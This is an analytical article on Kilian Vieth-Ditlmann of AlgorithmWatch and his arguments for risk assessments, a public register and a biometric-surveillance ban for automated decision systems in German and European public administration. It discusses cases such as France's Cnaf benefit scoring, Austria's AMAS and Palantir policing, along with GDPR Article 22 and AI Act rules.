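# Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann on automated decisions in public administration

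## Who Vieth-Ditlmann is and why he wants stricter duties for public authorities

Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann is Head of Policy at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates algorithmic systems and campaigns for rules on them. His AlgorithmWatch staff profile, *Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann*, lists his subjects as algorithmic decision-making in the public sector and the sustainability of AI. Before joining AlgorithmWatch, he worked on surveillance at the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, particularly legal limits on government access to data and the oversight of intelligence services. Before that, he did research at the Centre for Internet and Human Rights and advised clients on political communication. He wants German and European authorities to assess the risks of automated systems before using them, enter them all in a compulsory public register, give the people affected a remedy,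 and keep biometric identification out of public spaces.

He has made much of this case jointly with others. His reasons appear most fully in a submission to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia that he wrote with his AlgorithmWatch colleague Pia Sombetzki, *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion der FDP* (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2023). The design of the register comes from *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland* (Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta, 2025). He has also appeared alone. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) lists him among the experts whom the committee on digital affairs invited to its hearing on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Two further texts make the same case, but they are AlgorithmWatch's, so one cannot simply credit him with their wording. *The algorithmic administration* names him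 only as the contact person, and *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* does not name him at all.

### Deciding and preparing a decision

An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes, prepares or steers a decision about people. It may follow fixed rules. In Denmark, the full rate of a social benefit depends on whether the claimant worked 225 hours in the previous year, and a private consultancy built a tool to check this automatically. Anyone who has the claimant's hours can redo the calculation by hand. Danish municipalities had to do so when the tool failed, according to AlgorithmWatch's explainer.

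A statistical system is harder to check. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) describes AMAS, a system developed by the Austrian public employment service, AMS. AMAS calculated a jobseeker's chances of finding work from their age, gender, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, employment history and the state of the regional labour market. It then sorted jobseekers into high, medium and low groups. The service intended to focus on the middle group, where it expected support to make the most difference. A jobseeker cannot verify such a probability from her own file, because it depends on how other people with similar records have fared.

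AMAS supplied a figure, and an adviser then had the final say on the group. This is the usual division of labour. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, find that German authorities have barely used fully automated procedures so far, but that software that supports decisions has reached many fields. They also warn of automation bias, because most people overestimate algorithms and officials may simply adopt the recommendation instead of exercising the discretion that the law gives them.

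### The argument from having no alternative

The 2023 submission responded to a motion by the FDP, a liberal party, to try out generative AI in the state's offices and help staff use it lawfully. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann acknowledge that the risks often resemble those in the private sector. But they argue that the people concerned are in a different position, because citizens cannot switch to another provider or escape the authority responsible for them. They add that authorities can often draw on sensitive personal data and that their decisions frequently have far-reaching consequences.

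From this they conclude that authorities should use a system only if it brings a real benefit, avoids harm, leaves people their autonomy and is fair. They ask for binding guidelines to make officials observe these conditions, and they call transparency the necessary first step. A claimant who does not know that software scored her application has no reason to contest the score, and a parliament cannot debate systems it does not know are running. AlgorithmWatch's recommendations add that people also need affordable and effective remedies, and the organisation wants to ban uses that are incompatible with fundamental rights.

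The argument depends mainly on people's lack of choice, since private companies also hold sensitive data and a refused mortgage can alter a life as much as a refused permit. A customer can try another bank, but a claimant cannot take her case to another welfare office. This difference is one of degree, because nobody chooses the credit agency that scores them. The recommendations strengthen the argument by adding that the law has long bound public authorities to the principle of legality and to fundamental rights in ways that reflect their unusual position. On that reading, duties for ADM systems extend an existing burden and can be justified without claiming that the state is more dangerous than a bank.

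Human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may dislike an applicant without admitting it even to herself, and Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco write that one recognised benefit of automation is that it can reduce subjective bias and speed up decisions. The argument from lack of choice also applies to human officials, because a claimant who faces a prejudiced one has nowhere else to go either. Special duties for ADM systems therefore need a further premise, that existing protections work less well against software.

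That premise has some support. Botta (2025), in *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, points out that AI systems are not free of the unconscious prejudices of the people who develop and use them, and that their steps are often impossible to follow. A faulty model also affects more cases than a prejudiced official, because it repeats its error in every file while she handles only her own caseload. Since 1976, German law has also allowed authorities to skip the hearing when they issue decisions with automated equipment, and in some circumstances to omit the statement of reasons. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer want the exception for reasons to be read narrowly, and cite a commentary that dismisses it as dead law. But it is still in the statute, and it weakens the reply that people can question an automated notice like any other. The objection does establish that the software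 should be compared with the officials whose work it would take over. The demand for a real benefit implies this comparison, though the submission does not state it explicitly.

A fair argument also has to count the benefits of automation. Botta, Vieth-Ditlmann's co-author on the register, writes that without more automation the administration cannot cope with its growing workload or its shortage of staff. He adds that the manual system fails people too, since only a minority of those entitled to German funds for children's education and participation claim them, although these funds are part of the minimum for a dignified life. Software that helps with applications, he writes, might reach more of those entitled.

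Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues concede that AI systems can make the administration more productive if it uses them sensibly and for well-chosen purposes, and the 2023 submission mentions many advantages. Neither text quantifies the gain. The disagreement with those who want faster automation is over the working hours that assessments and register entries would take from offices that have none to spare. But the shortage is also a reason for stricter duties. An official with too many files is least able to check a draft properly, so human review is likely to be weakest where the pressure to automate is greatest.

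### What the law already requires

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from the 2017 reforms, is Germany's general rule on full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, meaning room for its own judgement on how an open legal term applies. Broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations are among the few examples. North Rhine-Westphalia has an identical rule in its own law. Tax and social law are less strict and allow full automation unless something in the individual case calls for an official. Bavaria left the restrictions of section 35a out of its 2022 digital act. Scholars tend to think that a breach makes a decision unlawful but not void, and that it may sometimes have no consequence.

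Section 35a does not cover software that only prepares a decision, and German law places few other restrictions on such software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, therefore matters a great deal to the argument. It protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A member state may authorise such decisions by law if the law contains suitable safeguards. Read literally, the prohibition no longer applies if a human signs the decision.

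The EU Court of Justice rejected that reading on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan, and banks then decide whether to lend. The judges held that the score counts as an automated decision if the bank's refusal depends heavily on it. Two weeks later, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann applied the ruling to public offices. They wrote that the prohibition may apply if an official bases a decision with legal effect on text from ChatGPT, and that after the SCHUFA ruling one should assume that AI systems for drafting decisions "could" come under Article 22.

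The Freiburg think tank cep also thought, in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, that the reasoning might extend to AI-supported draft decisions. That prospect alarms people who want more automation. Slides from the German e-government network NEGZ, *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), present the provision as a show-stopper for AI in administration.

However, what holds for a score may not hold for a draft. A score describes a person and favours an outcome. A draft may do the same if the software proposes rejecting an application and the official signs. The inference from scores to drafts is plausible in such cases, but much weaker when the official has already decided and only wants the wording, because it is then hard to see what the software has determined.

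On 21 December 2023, the same day as the submission, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on a public-sector system, AMAS. A lower court had found no automated decision because the advisers had the final say. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, the higher court had waited for the SCHUFA ruling and then disagreed. It held that the calculated chances could themselves be the decision if they strongly influenced how advisers grouped jobseekers. Instructions not to accept the figure without question did not by themselves rule this out. The court also found that Austrian labour-market law lacked the authorisation that Article 22 requires, and it sent the case back.

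On 1 September 2025 the lower court found for the employment service a second time. According to *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, the court's reason was that advisers had kept full authority to decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers were trained to judge a person's prospects independently, had express permission to correct the system's values, and that a personal interview preceded every assessment. By then the service had had to delete its data and the project was over, as the news site VOL.AT reported in *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The system will therefore not go into regular operation, which would have shown how often advisers corrected its values.

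German courts have since applied the SCHUFA ruling to credit scoring. The Bayreuth regional court (2025), in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, held that a score can itself be the decision even where a third party formally decides, and that a firm that pays for scores is presumed to rely on them unless someone proves otherwise. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports on a Wiesbaden ruling of November 2025. A consumer with a score of 85.96 per cent had lost a loan, and the judges required SCHUFA to explain which factors had produced the score and how each was weighted.

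Later case law therefore partly supports the inference. A public authority's preparatory software can fall under Article 22, depending on how officials use it, but none of these rulings concerns a text from a generative model. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's complaint that the Court of Justice replaced a clear test, whether a human took part, with an uncertain one that is hard to prove. The criticism is fair, and it gives Vieth-Ditlmann's demand for transparency some unexpected support, since only the authority knows how heavily its staff rely on a system. The Bayreuth presumption would not obviously help a claimant against an office that runs its own software. Austria is now trying to supply the missing authorisation by statute. Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026), in *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*,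 welcome the draft in principle on behalf of the digital rights group epicenter.works.

The AI Act instead sorts AI systems into four risk classes. It bans some practices; the LVR, an association of local authorities in the Rhineland, gives social scoring as an example in its summary of the Act. High-risk systems, including those that authorities use to decide on welfare benefits, are lawful but subject to strict duties. The main duty for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems face almost no new obligations. A purely rule-based tool like the Danish one probably falls outside the Act, though Article 22 can still apply.

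The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies, were due to apply in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the end of 2027, a German welfare office that introduces a high-risk system must therefore follow Article 22 and the rules on automated procedure, neither of which requires it to tell the public that the system exists.

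## Cases from welfare, employment services, asylum and policing

*The algorithmic administration*, an explainer by AlgorithmWatch, opens with the French family benefits agency, Cnaf, which scored its claimants for years before outsiders learned how the score worked. The explainer also covers an Austrian employment service, the German migration office and the Bavarian police. Its accounts are short, and court papers and official figures do not always support them.

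### A risk score for French benefit claimants

Every month Cnaf's software analyses the data of more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores. These figures come from *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a press release by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that is suing the agency. Inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. A low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits raise a score.

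The agency, Cnaf, describes its method in a press pack, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The current version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each characteristic of a household by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the household has been overpaid by more than 600 euros over six months. Such an overpayment can result from fraud but also from a misunderstood form.

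Soizic Pénicaud, a digital rights researcher, trained people who worked with claimants. One caseworker told her that she could only tell people it was "the algorithm's fault" when they had trouble with the system. Pénicaud and several organisations filed freedom of information requests and obtained details in November 2023. AlgorithmWatch writes that analyses then showed the system treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people in general as potential fraud risks. It says this led in many cases to automated benefit suspensions and debts, and that the algorithm affected 13 million households.

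Cnaf scored those 13 million households but investigated far fewer. Inspectors carried out 2.5 million of its 31.5 million checks in 2024, on documents or in person. Cnaf used the score to select 6.5 per cent of these, or about 160,000. It prefers to say that the score accounts for less than 1 per cent of all checks. That is correct, but the total includes automatic comparisons with other authorities' data, which a household may never notice. Cnaf also says that an inspector decides whether to open a check, and that a check can lead to back payments as well as a demand for repayment. The plaintiffs, too, describe a tool that selects people for checks, so if benefits stopped automatically, a later step must have stopped them.

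The details from November 2023 cannot have included the source code then in use either. Cnaf used a model from 2018 until January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had requested the source code for that model on 28 January 2026 and was still waiting for an answer.

Fifteen organisations had asked the agency to stop using the score. It did not reply, and under French law its silence counted as a refusal from 16 September 2024. The organisations challenge that refusal in an application that Amnesty International (2024) published in English. The case has been before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, since October 2024 and is based on data protection and non-discrimination. In a later brief, La Quadrature du Net and the other plaintiffs argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. They report that the French ombudsperson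 confirmed serious discrimination in an opinion of October 2025, and that an internal Cnaf study from the same year found discriminatory effects. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, including AlgorithmWatch, which is therefore a party to the dispute it describes. The plaintiffs want the judges to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice and expected a hearing in spring 2026.

Cnaf has made concessions. It left nationality, gender, address and records of earlier checks out of the 2026 model, and on 15 January it published the code with all the weights. According to La Quadrature du Net, it was still defending the secrecy of that code in court five days later. The new model keeps variables that can act as proxies for the excluded ones. One is whether a guardianship body manages the file, which is likely to single out some disabled people. The model also includes maintenance payments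 for older periods, which mostly concern separated parents.

The agency regards a claimant's economic situation as unavoidable in such a model. This has some justification, because a household with fluctuating earnings and several means-tested benefits has more to declare and so more to get wrong. An accurate forecast of overpayments will therefore pick out poorer households even if nobody intended it to. The agency's own ethics committee has raised the question of whether that justifies checking them more often. According to its minutes (Cnaf, 2025), the Council of Europe has advised against such targeting models since 2017, and a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid. Random checks would show how many overpayments go to households with low scores, which inspectors cannot learn from the files that the score selects.

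The fraud Cnaf detects is modest compared with this burden. Cnaf reports that the total detected by all its methods rose from 449.2 million euros in 2024 to 508.8 million in 2025. The 2024 figure is about 0.4 per cent of the 108.6 billion euros it paid out that year.

Denmark's 225-hour tool went wrong even though it made no forecasts. The rule reduces the benefit for people who worked less than 225 hours, though AlgorithmWatch's explainer misstates it as granting them the full benefit. A software error cut many claimants' payments, and the manual review that followed took between thirty minutes and three hours per case.

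### Jobseekers in Austria

AMAS, the Austrian scoring model, never went into regular operation, so the case against it rests on its design and legal basis. A lower score would not always have hurt a jobseeker, because support was to be concentrated on the middle group. A woman whose care responsibilities moved her from the high group to the middle might have gained a training place, while one who dropped from the middle to the low group might have lost hers.

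A model of this kind learns from past careers. If employers used to pass over mothers, the forecast for a mother will be worse, and it may well be accurate. Using that forecast to ration help is unfair because people can then lose public support because employers treated them badly. The Austrian courts dealt only with who took the decision, so the service's victory in September 2025 did not settle whether the grouping is fair.

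The service's later careers chatbot makes no decisions about people. It runs on ChatGPT, cost 300,000 euros and answers questions about jobs and training. According to AlgorithmWatch, it advised women to take up gender studies and men to go into IT. Anyone can test for such a difference by asking the same question twice and changing only the gender. But language models' answers vary between attempts, so a few striking pairs show that the bias occurs but don't measure its extent, and AlgorithmWatch does not say how many attempts its example is based on. A jobseeker can ignore the advice, so this is a milder case than AMAS. But a woman using the chatbot is also less likely to discover the problem, because she never sees what it tells men.

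### Dialect and origin in German asylum procedures

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses software that is supposed to recognise asylum seekers' dialects to help establish their identity and origin. AlgorithmWatch reports that scientists consider the method pseudoscientific, and fears the results will influence asylum decisions. This is the least supported of AlgorithmWatch's main cases, because it gives no error rate and describes no applicant harmed by the software.

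The office has to infer a dialect from a recording and then a country from the dialect. Even if the software identified every dialect correctly, the office could still infer the wrong country, because dialects cross borders and a child who grew up in a refugee camp may speak like the neighbours there. An error rate measured on speakers of known dialects would leave out such mistakes.

Having an official decide, and treat the software's result as one clue among several, is a reasonable safeguard if the file contains other evidence. But such software is most useful to an office when an applicant has no papers, and then the official has little to check the result against. A wrong result can also make a truthful applicant look like a liar and so cast doubt on the rest of her account.

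The interior ministry also wants BAMF to compare photographs of asylum seekers with faces on the internet. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) warns that an application could fail because the applicant happened to appear in a picture beside a wanted person. This could happen even if the software recognises the face correctly, because an official could draw the wrong conclusion from the picture.

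### Police data analysis

Police forces in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria use Gotham, a program by the US company Palantir that searches many databases at once. An officer who enters a name can see addresses, fines and a criminal record within seconds and combine them with data from phones and social media (DW, *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software*, 2025). Police files also cover victims, witnesses and people who reported a crime, and a search can bring them to an investigator's attention without their knowledge.

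AlgorithmWatch writes that, according to a February 2023 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, Hesse and Hamburg should not have used the Palantir software. The judgment itself struck down the provisions in the two states' police laws that allowed automated data analysis for crime prevention. These provisions violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of data about them, because they set no adequate threshold for such a serious intrusion. Hamburg's provision, which the police had not yet used, was void immediately. Hesse could keep its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 while it wrote a new one.

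The judges did not ban Palantir or automated analysis as such. In heise online's *Police Data Analysis*, Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which had brought the complaint against Hesse, says the court's principle is that more extensive analysis must meet stricter requirements.

A few weeks after the judgment, the Bavarian police were testing a Palantir system of their own. In November 2023 it emerged that the test used personal data from police databases. Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, told the same event that the test had run for months on real people from Bavaria and other states. According to heise online, the state's data protection commissioner, Thomas Petri, learned of it from the press, and the police had no viable legal basis at the time. This is the critics' account, but its main point does not depend on their wider view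 of Palantir. Using people's data in a test is just as intrusive as using it in regular police work, and a register limited to systems in operational use would have missed this one.

By May 2025 the Bavarian police had used the system in about 100 cases, including the attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich in September 2024. According to DW, Alexander Poitz, deputy chairman of a police union, credits automated analysis with helping officers bring that situation under control relatively quickly. His example makes the benefit plausible but does not show how much longer ordinary searches would have taken.

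Such powers have continued to spread despite the judgment. Bavarian law allows the police to use the software even without any sign of danger, and the GFF has complaints pending against Bavaria and other states. Reports from 2026 on the news site netzpolitik.org, collected under *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, describe one state after another rewriting its police law. North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection commissioner doubts that her state's new rule is lawful. Green party members in Baden-Württemberg voted by a large majority to end the Palantir contract immediately, but the state government under the Green premier Cem Özdemir is keeping it.

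### The argument for banning remote biometric identification

Vieth-Ditlmann's strictest demand is a ban without exceptions on remote biometric identification in all public space. This technology recognises people at a distance by comparing their face, gait or voice with a database. He gave his reasons in person on 15 May 2024, and the Bundestag transcript records them.

He argued that the technology would abolish anonymity in public, which people need to exercise other rights, such as the right to demonstrate. Merely building the infrastructure, he said, would deter people from exercising those rights. He added that such systems always discriminate strongly, intentionally or not.

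Anke Domscheit-Berg, a member of parliament for the Left, asked Vieth-Ditlmann about searches of recorded footage. The AI Act bans the police from identifying people live, with some exceptions, but only classes later identification as high-risk. He saw no logical basis for the distinction. The Act does not define when "later" begins, so police could wait briefly and then search, although the Act forbids them to evade the ban in this way. He considered searches of recorded footage more dangerous than live identification in some respects, because they allow the police to compile profiles of behaviour and give them a reason to store recordings for longer.

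Technical progress may weaken the discrimination argument against facial recognition, but it strengthens the anonymity argument. In a test at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the software wrongly flagged about one person in 200 as wanted. AlgorithmWatch puts this at 600 false reports a day, which implies about 120,000 passers-by. If twelve wanted people had walked past and the software had spotted them all, 98 per cent of the alarms would still have been false. Better software produces fewer false alarms and may narrow the gaps between groups, but it also recognises more people correctly, which leaves them less anonymous. The case for a permanent ban therefore has to rest on anonymity and deterrence.

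The security case is strongest in the situations covered by the AI Act's exceptions, such as the search for an abducted person or an imminent terrorist attack. A ban without exceptions would forbid the police to search live camera images for a kidnapped child. The best available answer is Vieth-Ditlmann's point that police can use an exception at short notice only if cameras and software are already in place, and that people walking past cannot tell whether the software is running. This argument is persuasive against permanent installations, but less so against a mobile camera that officers set up for one search on a judge's order and then remove.

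He also told the committee that Germany had no legal basis for either form of identification, and he asked the Bundestag to write the ban into the law implementing the AI Act. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, confirmed that the police could no longer rely on the existing powers, but said the states could create new ones if these met the Constitutional Court's high standards.

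In September 2024, the federal government proposed two bills that would have allowed the police and BAMF to compare faces and voices with publicly accessible material on the internet. Vieth-Ditlmann wrote AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur „Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung“* (2024) for an alliance against face recognition. He argues that the AI Act prohibits AI systems that build face databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet, and makes no exception for the police. Since the authorities could not search the internet without such a system, he concludes, they could not lawfully use the new power.

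This argument is strong for a search of the whole internet, because nobody can compare a face with billions of pictures without first collecting and indexing them. It is weaker for a search of a few named accounts, because such a search is hardly untargeted. In that case he has to rely on his constitutional objections, mainly that the search is secret and affects everyone whose face or voice is online.

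Legislation has since moved away from his position. In March 2024 AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024) warned members of the Bundestag that the AI Act's exceptions would invite states to expand surveillance. In mid-2026 the Bundestag approved AI cameras at railway stations. According to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, the governing coalition had widened the bill shortly before the vote so that software could identify people, classify their behaviour and follow them from camera to camera. Berlin is introducing cameras that assess behaviour, which is different from identifying people, and the Left and the Greens have challenged the city's new police law in its constitutional court. The implementing law in which Vieth-Ditlmann wanted to include the ban was still a bill in March 2026, when his colleague Sombetzki submitted her comments on it, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026).

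### How often such systems fail

AlgorithmWatch chose its cases to illustrate what can go wrong, and the failures call for different remedies. Better testing might have caught the errors in the Danish tool and in an Italian program that sent teachers to distant schools despite vacancies nearby. In France and Bavaria, the authorities kept essential facts from the people concerned, which testing would not have changed. Hesse's police lacked a valid statute for their system, and a Dutch benefits agency unlawfully tracked visitors to its website, so both systems would have been illegal even if they had worked perfectly.

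Collecting more such cases would not show how often automated systems fail, because systems that work rarely attract journalists or lawsuits. The French figures do not provide a failure rate either. They include the number of checks the score prompted in 2024, but not how many of those checks found nothing or how well an inspector would have chosen files without the score. To measure the failure rate, a researcher would have to start from all the systems in use, including those nobody has complained about, and compare their errors with those of the officials who did the work before.

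## Assessing a system before an authority uses it

Vieth-Ditlmann wants authorities to look for such failures while a system is still being planned. In their 2023 submission, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann advise authorities to examine each use separately, because the risks depend on where and how an authority uses the software. They recommend an AI impact assessment in addition to the data protection impact assessment, and refer authorities to a questionnaire that AlgorithmWatch published in June 2021. Michele Loi, who researches algorithmic fairness, wrote the questionnaire with Anna Mätzener, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp. It came out of a study of AI in public administration that AlgorithmWatch and the University of Basel carried out for the Canton of Zurich.

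### The two checklists

The first checklist has 19 questions on possible harm, fairness and autonomy, which the authority answers as early as possible in the planning phase. Some concern the technology, for instance whether the system processes specially protected data or relies on a statistical model of human behaviour. Others concern whether the person affected can insist on a procedure without the software, whether she could prove a decision wrong without going to court, and whether the harm of a wrong decision is fully reversible. One question is about the staff, who may lack the knowledge to criticise a recommendation even if they have the power to overrule it.

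A flow chart then shows what the authority has to do. If even one answer signals a risk, the authority must produce a transparency report, and further such answers add to what the report must cover. If no answer signals a risk and the staff see no other ethical problem, AlgorithmWatch recommends only that they keep a record of their answers.

Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann describe this first stage as a kind of quick test, short enough to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy and find the critical points fast. It saves less work than that suggests, because a report is due if the software influences what an office decides about an individual, and nearly every ADM system does. AlgorithmWatch's example of a tool without such influence is a spell checker. The short list therefore mostly lets offices skip the sections that don't matter for their system. An advantage of the low threshold is that even Denmark's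 225-hour tool would have needed a report on how the authority had tested it and what staff should do if it failed.

AlgorithmWatch gives several reasons why the checklist produces no risk score. Government tools in New Zealand and Canada use levels such as "moderate" and "high" without giving criteria for telling them apart. Officials will tend to choose a lower level if they would have to do the extra work a high one requires, but may choose a higher level to protect themselves if they can leave that work to colleagues. Counting the people affected, as World Economic Forum guidelines suggest, could make a system look harmless even if it seriously hurts a small group.

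A European Commission method for EU-funded researchers keeps such levels. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that it rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and does not average the results across rights, so good results for other rights cannot hide serious damage to one. Choosing a level still takes judgement, but so does answering AlgorithmWatch's questions, since an official can also be generous in deciding whether some harm is "fully reversible".

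The second checklist has 20 items, which the authority works through over the life of the project. Before designing the system, the authority states what problem it wants to solve and who is responsible, including who will answer people's complaints. After the tests, it reports how it measured accuracy and bias, how the system compares with the previous procedure, and what unfairness remains and why. Once the system is running, the authority adds whether staff or affected people have challenged the results. It has to start writing early because it can produce some of this information only while the project is under way.

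In 2021 AlgorithmWatch wanted authorities to publish the finished report in a compulsory register. If they had a legitimate reason to withhold it, such as data protection, they were to state in the register who had received it. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann ask for a standardised summary in a public register. A summary is easier to read and compare, but an office could easily leave out any mention of the remaining unfairness when it shortens the report.

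AlgorithmWatch has since revised the tool. Its *Publications* lists the new version's page under 25 June 2025, and a notice of the revision on the old version's page is dated 16 December. According to *Using AI responsibly*, the two checklists remain, but the tool is now for companies as well as authorities. The report's three parts cover the goals, the measurements and responsibilities, and the results. AlgorithmWatch recommends that organisations share the report internally and "optimally" with the public, and it still recommends a register that contains the results for the public sector.

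The most important addition is a panel method from a partner organisation, Intersections, which brings affected people and the employees who use a system into the assessment. The 2021 version was weak on this point. In its worked example, a fictional Swiss canton wants to predict which prisoners will reoffend after release. The canton identifies the people affected by brainstorming with prosecutors, judges and lawyers, without any prisoners.

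### An invented example

In a fictional example, an employment office has 100 training places and 400 applicants. It wants to buy software that learns from the records of former participants, predicts how likely each applicant is to find work after the course, and ranks the applicants accordingly. A caseworker would then allocate the places.

The records include health impairments, so the first answer alone means the office must write a report, with a section on privacy. The ranking influences who gets a place, so the report also needs sections on fairness, testing and errors. Applicants cannot opt out, and someone who doesn't get a place cannot prove that she would have found work. The office must therefore say who will answer challenges, whether it will monitor the system, and how the software compares with the caseworkers' earlier choices. Because the prediction is statistical, the office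 must also measure bias.

The office tests the software on 400 former participants who found work, 100 of them single parents. The software would have ranked 30 of the single parents (30 per cent) too low to get a place, but only 45 of the other 300 (15 per cent). The report has to disclose this difference and explain why the office cannot remove it. For honesty, it should also state that the test covers only people who once got a place, since the office cannot know how those it turned away would have done.

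The procedure does not determine whether 30 per cent against 15 is acceptable. If the report shows that the system is inadequate, AlgorithmWatch expects the authority to rethink the project's goal or invest more in a solution, but it sets no limit beyond which the authority must give the system up. In the fictional Swiss report, the entry for who deals with challenges from the people affected is "No one", which AlgorithmWatch does not present as good practice. It argues that honest reports make gradual improvement possible. That is plausible for the office, but gradual improvement does little to help the applicants whom the office turns away in the meantime.

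### Article 27 and the Dutch assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment by public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The requirement applies to high-risk systems, except those in critical infrastructure. The training ranking would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists access to vocational training among the high-risk uses.

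Before first using the system, the employment office would have to state how it intends to use it, how often and for how long, whom this is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It would also have to describe how staff will supervise the system and what will happen if harm occurs. The AI Act provides for a standard questionnaire to make this easier, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft.

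The office sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the body that supervises AI systems, and enters a summary in the EU database. It does not need anyone's approval before it starts. *KI und Grundrechte*, Reichel's slides from the EU's fundamental rights agency, points to a further check in Article 77, which gives the authorities that protect fundamental rights their own powers, including access to documentation.

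An assessment under Article 27 is thus legally required and goes to a recipient outside the office, unlike one made with AlgorithmWatch's tool. The tool covers more systems, because AlgorithmWatch wants an assessment of every ADM system in the public sector, including those that follow fixed rules. It is also available now, while the duty under Article 27 begins in December 2027. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, warns that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems onto the market before then. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), to which AlgorithmWatch contributed, says the amending law rolls back safeguards before they apply.

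The Netherlands has had a public tool for such assessments since before the AI Act. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), known in Dutch as IAMA, has four parts, in which a team discusses why it wants an algorithm, what data and kind of algorithm it will use, how it will use the results, and which fundamental rights are at stake. In the last part, the team must also consider whether any interference with those rights is proportionate to the aim, and a project can fail on this question. AlgorithmWatch's checklists contain no equivalent question.

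IAMA also assigns each participant a role. Legal advisers and experts in the relevant field are involved throughout, while a citizen panel and interest groups are involved in only one of the four parts. According to NL Digital Government, a newer version is simpler, has separate guidance and marks the questions relevant to Article 27. A Dutch authority could therefore use the same discussion for both IAMA and Article 27.

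### Self-assessment, routine and the shortage of staff

In all three procedures, the authority that wants the system also assesses it. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), from the US research institute Data & Society, criticises "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics" because it may leave people unable to measure and contest the harm they experience. An authority can find its own faults, as Cnaf reportedly did, but Cnaf had already been scoring households for years.

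AlgorithmWatch's main reply is that the authority should publish its answers so that researchers, journalists and the people affected can check them. This only works if somebody reads them. AlgorithmWatch concedes that transparency may produce accountability only where a subject attracts public attention, and a ranking for training places in one district may never attract any. Involving affected people is the stronger reply, since they have a reason to look closely and can do it before the office buys a system. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann want assessments to include as diverse a range of groups as possible, including civil society and the people affected.

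In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU asks for the same under the AI Act, and also for a record of the discussions and decisions. The record would show whether the office had answered objections or only listened to them. But a panel cannot replace an outside check, because the office still chooses whom to invite and whether to follow their advice.

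Questionnaires can also become routine. Digital Austria's *Checkliste für ethische KI in der Verwaltung* (2024) has officials tick yes or no. One question is whether the AI system's use is guaranteed not to impair citizens' fundamental rights in any way. Nobody can honestly guarantee that, but an official who wants to go ahead will tick yes. AlgorithmWatch's tool is less prone to this problem because officials have to give reasons for their answers and describe their tests, although a busy office could copy those passages from another office's report. The Dutch government says IAMA is for dialogue and should not serve as a simple checklist. A discussion is harder to copy, but it takes time from more people.

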